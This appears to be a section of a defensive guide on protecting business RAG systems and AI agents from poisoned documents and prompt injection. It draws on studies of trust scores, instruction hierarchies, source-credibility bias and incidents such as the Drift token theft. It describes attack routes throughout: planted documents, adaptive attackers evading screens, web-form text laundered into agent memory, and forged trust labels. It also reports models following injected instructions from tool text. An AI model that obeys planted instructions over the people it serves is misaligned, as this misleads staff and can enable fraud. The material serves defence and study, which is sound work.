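The system keeps the document in all three cases, even when the company has already labelled it as poisoned, because consistency and relevance alone take it past the cut-off. The company could remove it in the first two cases by raising the cut-off to 0.65. In the third case it scores 0.84, but so does an honest document from the same approved account with the same consistency and relevance, so no cut-off can remove the poisoned document and keep the honest one.

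Mohanty and colleagues tested the whole system on 100 questions, with five planted documents for each. Against an attacker who had not adapted to the defence, it cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. A separate screen that examines each document's text accounted for nearly all of that reduction, so the trust score could add little. Once the attacker adapted, the screen caught none of the planted documents, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On a second set of questions the figures were 85% and 86%, so the increase may not generalise, but the defence gave no real protection on either set.

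The trust score failed partly because planted documents all support the same false answer, so they share a lot of wording, which raises their consistency scores. Mohanty and colleagues had expected planted documents to score higher than genuine ones on consistency only once they made up half of the retrieved set, but on the first set of questions it happened at about 21%. When the three models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted documents, which were sometimes the genuine ones, and tried again.

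This test also favoured the score more than an attack through a hijacked supplier would. The planted documents were labelled as poisoned and the genuine ones counted as unknown, which gave the genuine ones an advantage of 0.18. Mohanty and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, since a company that could already label poisoned documents would hardly need the defence. If the planted documents had come from an approved account, they would instead have had an advantage of 0.225 over documents from unknown sources.

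### Checking again when something changes

Approval based on a score or an allowlist need not be permanent. A company can check a supplier again whenever its payment details or behaviour change.

A change to payment details is the better trigger for the check. A thief who wants the furniture maker's money usually has to get his own account number into its records, so he can't avoid the check by writing a more convincing email. Changes to phone numbers and email domains should trigger it too, and whoever makes the call should ignore any phone number that changed in the last few months and use the previous one.

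Unusual behaviour is weaker evidence. In Barracuda's test, the request for new bank details matched the CEO's usual tone and named a real transaction, so a tool looking for odd wording would probably have missed it. The usual amounts and timing are harder for a thief in a hurry to imitate.

An imperfect alarm may still be worth having. In the earlier example, established suppliers sent 700 documents a month, two of them fraudulent. Suppose an alarm flags 35 of the 700, including one of the frauds. Staff would find that fraud by checking the flagged documents, which would take three and a half hours. A random sample of 35 would have only about a 10% chance of including either fraud. These numbers are invented. A patient thief who sends invoices of the usual size on the usual day would also set off no alarm.

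### Revoking access quickly

The Drift case shows how long an attacker can hold working access. Salesloft confirmed that intruders were in its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The first known misuse came on 8 August, so the intruders may have held the tokens for more than five weeks by then. Twelve days later, on 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.

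Attackers who automate their work can need far less than twelve days. Microsoft describes one automated email fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. A company that can suspend a supplier only after a meeting the next morning would have acted too late to stop that campaign.

Tokens that expire automatically help even if nobody notices the theft, and Larsen and colleagues recommend time limits on sessions. But short expiry would not have been enough against the Drift intruders. The Hacker News reports that they also stole refresh tokens, which programs use to get a new token when the old one expires. After a theft like this, someone has to cancel the refresh tokens as well.

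The furniture maker should be able to suspend a supplier everywhere with one action, including in the mail allowlist, the portal and any connector. Otherwise a clerk may block the supplier's email while the agent keeps collecting its invoices from a shared folder. Any clerk should be able to start a suspension, since a mistaken one delays an honest invoice by perhaps a day, but lifting it should take two people. The company also depends on the supplier to report a break-in promptly. It can set a deadline for this in the contract, but that doesn't help if the supplier hasn't noticed the break-in.

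### Limiting what one document can do

Revocation takes time, so it matters how much an attacker can do before it happens. With a daily limit on automatic payments, the greatest possible loss is:

loss = daily limit × days until someone revokes access

If the agent may pay one supplier up to £20,000 a day and nobody notices the thief for 12 days, he could take £240,000. If the limit instead covers all payments to a newly changed account until a person confirms it, he could take at most £20,000, however long he goes unnoticed. A compulsory phone call to confirm the account would be better still, because it in effect sets the limit to zero. A limit above zero is most useful where a call isn't practical, such as when the agent orders small supplies.

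Limits can also apply to retrieval. Mohanty and colleagues suggest a quota on how many retrieved documents may come from one source. They did not test the quota, but with the text screen bypassed, the attack succeeded on 13% of questions when one of the five retrieved documents was planted, 42% when two were, and 99% when all five were. A quota of one document per sender might therefore prevent most of the damage from a hijacked account.

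A per-source quota can exclude documents a business needs. If the clerk asks what the packaging supplier charges, the contract, the price list and the latest amendment may all have come from that supplier. A quota of one would drop two of them, and one of those might contain the current price. A quota is better suited to questions that many independent sources address.

### Tracing and removing what is already stored

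Revoking access stops new documents but doesn't remove the old ones. According to The Hacker News, advice after ForcedLeak included auditing stored leads for suspicious instructions, because a hostile form might have been sitting in the records until an employee asked about it.

A clean-up at the furniture maker could go as follows:

1. Find the earliest date on which the thief might have had access, which may be months before the first known fraud.
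2. Quarantine every document that came from the supplier's account or connector since then.
3. Find everything the software made from those documents, such as summaries, graph descriptions and saved answers.
4. Check each change to the supplier's records and each payment against evidence from elsewhere.
5. Restore the documents that pass and rebuild the search index without the rest.

How much staff have to check depends mostly on the starting date. If the supplier sends two documents a week and the thief may have had access for 24 weeks, staff have 48 documents to check, which takes about five hours at six minutes each. If they started from the first known fraud, two weeks ago, they would check only four, and a false price list from the first month would stay in the store.

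When the company doesn't know which account was compromised, it has to work backwards from a wrong answer. Mohanty and colleagues describe RAGForensics, an earlier system that repeatedly uses a language model to trace which stored texts caused a suspect answer. It supplements screening, since it works only after someone suspects a problem. They also mention that a saved answer can remain after its source document is gone. If the software stores answers to common questions, the clerk may keep seeing the thief's payment terms after the company has deleted his email.

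The company needs its own records for all this, because attackers delete evidence. Barracuda's testers used Copilot to find the messages about the fraud so they could delete them from the mailbox. The Drift intruders deleted records of their searches, but Larsen and colleagues say the logs survived. The furniture maker should therefore keep the original of each email and file, with its authentication results, where neither the supplier's account nor the agent can change them. If the software hasn't recorded which documents each summary came from, staff may have to rebuild every summary that could have used the supplier's documents.

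## Do trust labels reach the AI model, and does it heed them?

A record of which documents went into each summary helps a company clean up after a fraud. It also matters before any fraud, because scores, allowlists and information-flow control all label a document, for example as "approved supplier" or "untrusted", and act on that label later. If the company's software drops the label when it copies or summarises the text, these controls can't be applied. Even if the label reaches the model, the model may ignore it.

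### How a stranger's web form becomes an internal record

Suppose a stranger fills in the contact form on the furniture maker's website. He gives the packaging supplier's name and writes that its payment terms have changed from 60 days to 14. The website saves the entry in the customer database. That night an AI system summarises everything on file about the supplier, and the company's agent saves one line of the summary in its memory, a store of notes it can search in later sessions. Three months later a clerk asks the agent about the payment terms, and its memory search returns that note.

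| Step | Origin on record | What the system has lost | Metadata that would keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger submits the form | Public form, no login | Nothing yet | Channel, time, "identity not confirmed" |
| Website saves the entry | Supplier's file | That nobody confirmed the sender | An origin field that users can't edit |
| AI system writes the summary | AI system | Which line came from the form | The ID and label of every input |
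| Agent saves a note | Agent's memory | That the note came from a summary | A link to the summary and its inputs |
| Search returns the note | Internal record | Any sign of an outsider | The original label, which the search reads before ranking |

The first loss is easy to overlook because the entry appears under the supplier's name, where a clerk would expect it. ForcedLeak also began with a web form.

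By the last step, the claim looks more trustworthy than it did at the start, although nobody has checked it. If the company's search multiplies the similarity scores of web forms by 0.3 and those of internal notes by 0.9, the stranger's claim now gets three times as much weight.

Saving text to memory can also change the role in which the model receives it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how models handle conflicting instructions, and delivered saved memory notes as user messages. An agent built that way would give the stranger's saved words the same role as the clerk's requests.

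There is little published evidence on how often business systems lose labels in this way. The building-regulations thesis measured one case, in which LightRAG's graph descriptions no longer identified their source documents.

### Keeping the label on a summary

FIDES gives a summary the least trusted label among its inputs. This is safe, but it soon makes almost everything untrusted. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 monthly documents came from new or unrecognised senders. There is a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that a summary of ten random documents would include at least one of these. The company could instead summarise each sender's documents separately, or store each important fact as its own entry, linked to its source document.

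*OmniTrace* (2026), which presents a method for finding the evidence behind a model's answers, suggests that asking a model to cite its sources as it writes produces a poor record of what it used. One model, Qwen2.5-Omni, cited a valid source in only 82% of its answers about documents. Hiding passages chosen by the OmniTrace method also had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the same number of passages that the model cited. The software should therefore keep its own list of everything it gives the model. That list will include documents that didn't affect the summary, but it won't omit any that did.

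### Forwarded emails, attachments and merged files

An email often contains text by several people. Suppose the supplier's clerk answers a stranger's message, copies in the furniture maker, and leaves the stranger's text below her reply. The email passes DMARC for the supplier's domain, so the software may label all of it as the supplier's. A more careful system would separate the quoted text and treat it as written by a stranger unless it matches a message the furniture maker already has.

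Forwarding an email can also remove the original authentication result, leaving only the "From" line as ordinary text that anyone could have typed. If the company has kept the original email, its software can match the forwarded copy to the original and restore the label.

When software saves an email attachment to a shared folder, the file loses its link to the email. The "author" field inside a PDF can't replace that link, because the sender fills in the field. If the company trusts the folder, it also trusts the file. Storing the email's ID alongside the file's hash would preserve the link.

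When a clerk pastes three bids into one comparison document, the clerk becomes its author, so the bidders' text gets an employee's trust label. A RAG system then splits the document into passages. *GraphRAG under Fire* (J. Liang et al., 2025), a study of attacks on graph-based RAG, points out that a trust score is useful only if the system can trace each passage to its source. If the system can't tell which bidder wrote which passage, it should give the whole document the label of the least trusted bidder.

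### Which sources models believe

If trust labels reach the model, they might affect which facts it accepts and whose instructions it follows. The evidence on these two effects is rather different.

Wan and colleagues (2024) studied how a text's relevance and style influence a model's answer, but did not test the effect of who wrote it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested the effect of the source on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers wrote 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the headquarters of a fictional company. Each model chose between the two answers, first without sources and then with an invented source for each table. The researchers measured how far the sources shifted the probability of each answer, and swapped the order of the tables to cancel out any preference for the first.

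All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media accounts at the bottom. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Repetition overturned this ranking. When the same social media account's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's, and preferences shifted by about 30 percentage points on average. When two accounts shared a single table, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's. The models seem to have responded more to the number of copies than to the number of sources. This increases the risk in the web-form example, because the stranger's claim about payment terms is now in the database, the summary and the agent's memory, and a search could return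 all three.

Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. In one small model, training combined with a similar prompt cut the effect of repetition by almost four-fifths. A company could also remove duplicates before they reach the model, which is much easier if every copy links to the same original.

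The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, and most were older than those now on sale, so current systems may do better. Still, the preference for certain sources also appears in less artificial tasks. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of articles with the same meaning but different publishers' names. The larger models in particular had strong preferences, some of them sensible. When recommending readings, for example, the models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics but 19% for computer vision.

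Telling the models to ignore the source largely failed. What a model has learned about a brand may therefore counteract a company's own label. If an email labeled "unverified" mentions a well-known bank, the bank's name could influence the model more than the label does.

### False labels and forged names

A false trust label can often mislead AI models. Laddha and colleagues describe an experiment by Kumar and Chopra (2026) in which a note marked as a "verified source" supported a wrong answer to a trivia question. Seven of the eight models tested changed 45% to 88% of their previously correct answers after seeing the note.

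These experiments did not compare a true label with a forged copy of it, but there is little reason to expect a difference. If the words are the same, the model receives the same input and cannot tell the two apart.

Khan and colleagues also found that models usually treated a publisher's web address much like its name, provided the two looked similar. They warn that an attacker could exploit this by imitating a brand. One model also favored a genuine source less under a different identifier, preferring Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on the social network X.

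As with source ranking, the company's software has to assign the label itself and should keep it separate from anything the sender wrote.

### Writing a trust score beside the text

*GraphRAG under Fire* tests several defences to stop false text planted in a document store from changing the system's answers. For one defence, the researchers added a sentence to every paragraph rating its trustworthiness, with 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. On a set of questions that require several facts, the attack success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

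The other methods they tried were much less effective. Rewording the questions and letting the model use its own knowledge each reduced the rate by about 2 points or less on the same questions. Checking the model's reasoning for consistency stopped roughly 10% of attacks on two other question sets and had no effect on a third. A detector for unusual text that caught 80% of the false passages written by one model also flagged 60% of the genuine ones.

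This is encouraging for such a simple measure, but the researchers knew which text they had planted and gave it the lower score. Documents from a supplier's hijacked account would get 5 out of 5. If half the planted documents came from such accounts, and the attack succeeded with those as often as it does with no defence, the overall success rate would be about 67%, halfway between the rates with and without the scores. The test also covered only one question set, and the paper doesn't report how often the scores led the model to reject legitimate text from a questionable source.

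Another approach is to apply the score inside the model. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes an earlier method called CrAM, which reduces the attention that parts of the model give to words from documents with low credibility scores. A sender can't imitate this by typing a label into a document. But it requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a company that rents a model from a provider usually doesn't have.

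### Whose instructions models follow

Developers have tried to train models to rank instructions by their source. In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message, written by the model's provider, outranks the user, and the user outranks text returned by tools. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) reports that they made GPT-3.5 Turbo more resistant to prompt injection by training it this way. OpenAI has since added a level for application developers between the system message and the user. Outside documents usually arrive through tools, so they rank lowest.

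*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule as a process of elimination. The system message rules out some of the responses the model could give, then the developer's message rules out more, and so on down the ranking. The model should ignore any instruction that would leave no acceptable response.

Under this definition, the model can follow a lower-ranking instruction whenever it doesn't conflict with a higher one. That works for instructions from a user, but it is too permissive for instructions in an invoice. If an invoice includes an instruction to mark it urgent, and nobody has told the model not to, the model can comply because there is no conflict. OpenAI says models should ignore malicious instructions in tool output, which leaves the model to decide which instructions are malicious. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, take the stricter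 view that text from a tool has no authority to issue new instructions, even when the user's task can still be completed. The stricter view seems right for documents from outsiders.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with conflicting instructions. A second model wrote the lower-ranking instruction, tested it on GPT-5-Mini, and revised it to be more effective. Ordinary code then checked whether the response followed the higher-ranking instruction.

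| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranking instruction upheld, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, attacks resisted | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test, attacks resisted | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |

The last row is the most informative, because the attackers could keep revising their attempts. They were 127 paid workers, usually offered a $510 bounty for each combination of model and task type. Adding a monitor, which uses the same model to check each response for violations, reduced their success rate to 7.1%. They made dozens of attempts per task on average, so any single attempt rarely worked. The training modestly reduced the share of comparisons the model's answers won against an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

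Models vary widely in how often they follow the higher-ranking instruction. In July 2026, McCauley and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations, which did so in 32.9% to 97.8% of cases. On average, they followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user over text from a tool only 69.6% of the time. The second figure matters more here because it covers instructions in documents.

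Several models were also better at refusing unauthorised actions than at resisting instructions to change the language or facts of an answer. The furniture maker's agent might therefore refuse to send money but still report a wrong delivery date because of an instruction in a document. Warning the models that text from tools was untrusted helped only some of them.

### Finer rankings and the effect of position

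The hierarchy also doesn't distinguish between suppliers. A signed contract and a stranger's email both arrive as tool text, so they have the same rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn to work with fewer than five fixed levels, and that it is unclear whether they can handle many more.

Laddha and colleagues tested finer rankings on 14 open-weight models. They gave each instruction a priority number from 1 to 6 and told the model to follow the one with the lowest number. The best model did so in 98.5% of the replies that chose one of the instructions. But it sometimes did something else, and counting those replies as failures reduced the figure to 87.1% in the test with two priority levels. None of the models reliably reached 95% on that measure.

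They also found that the order of the text could matter more than its source. Depending on the model, the first of two conflicting instructions was followed 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, one family of models followed the policy 6% to 17% of the time, while OpenAI's two open-weight models followed it 63% and 76% of the time. A company that relies on a written policy should therefore test it with documents placed where its own system puts them.

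The models also seldom mentioned that the two instructions conflicted. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that obeyed one of them flagged the disagreement or hedged. The tests used short, harmless instructions and models that a company can run itself, so hosted models facing real attacks could do better or worse.

### Which labels to enforce in software

If one error could cost £18,400, a model that follows the ranking 94% of the time isn't reliable enough. Ordinary software can check a label before a payment and give the same result every time. The model's judgement is more useful where a rule would be hard to write and a person will read the result.

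| Decision | Who should apply the label |
|---|---|
| Whether a document can cause a payment or a change to a supplier's record | Software, before the tool runs |
| Which documents can answer questions about bank details or contract terms | Software, before retrieval |
| What the agent can save in memory, and with which label | Software, when the agent writes the note |
| Which of two conflicting market reports seems more convincing | Model, with both sources shown |
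| How much space a summary gives to each document | Model |

The second and third decisions are made in software because a model can't repeat a passage it never receives, and because one mislabelled note can affect every later answer that uses it. The written trust score from *GraphRAG under Fire* could still help with the last two decisions, where even a partial improvement is useful.

Software should also print the sources beside the answer, because the model's tone is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. In He's thesis, planted documents reduced the accuracy of the answers by 21.6 percentage points, but the share written in strongly assertive language fell by only 4.3 points. A clerk who sees "14 days" next to "public web form, identity not confirmed" has a much better reason to check the answer.

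None of these software checks works without a label, so the software should treat unlabelled text as untrusted. On the first day, that would include most of the company's older records. Confirming bank details and payment terms for 400 suppliers would take 100 hours at fifteen minutes each, and the company could start with the suppliers it pays the most.
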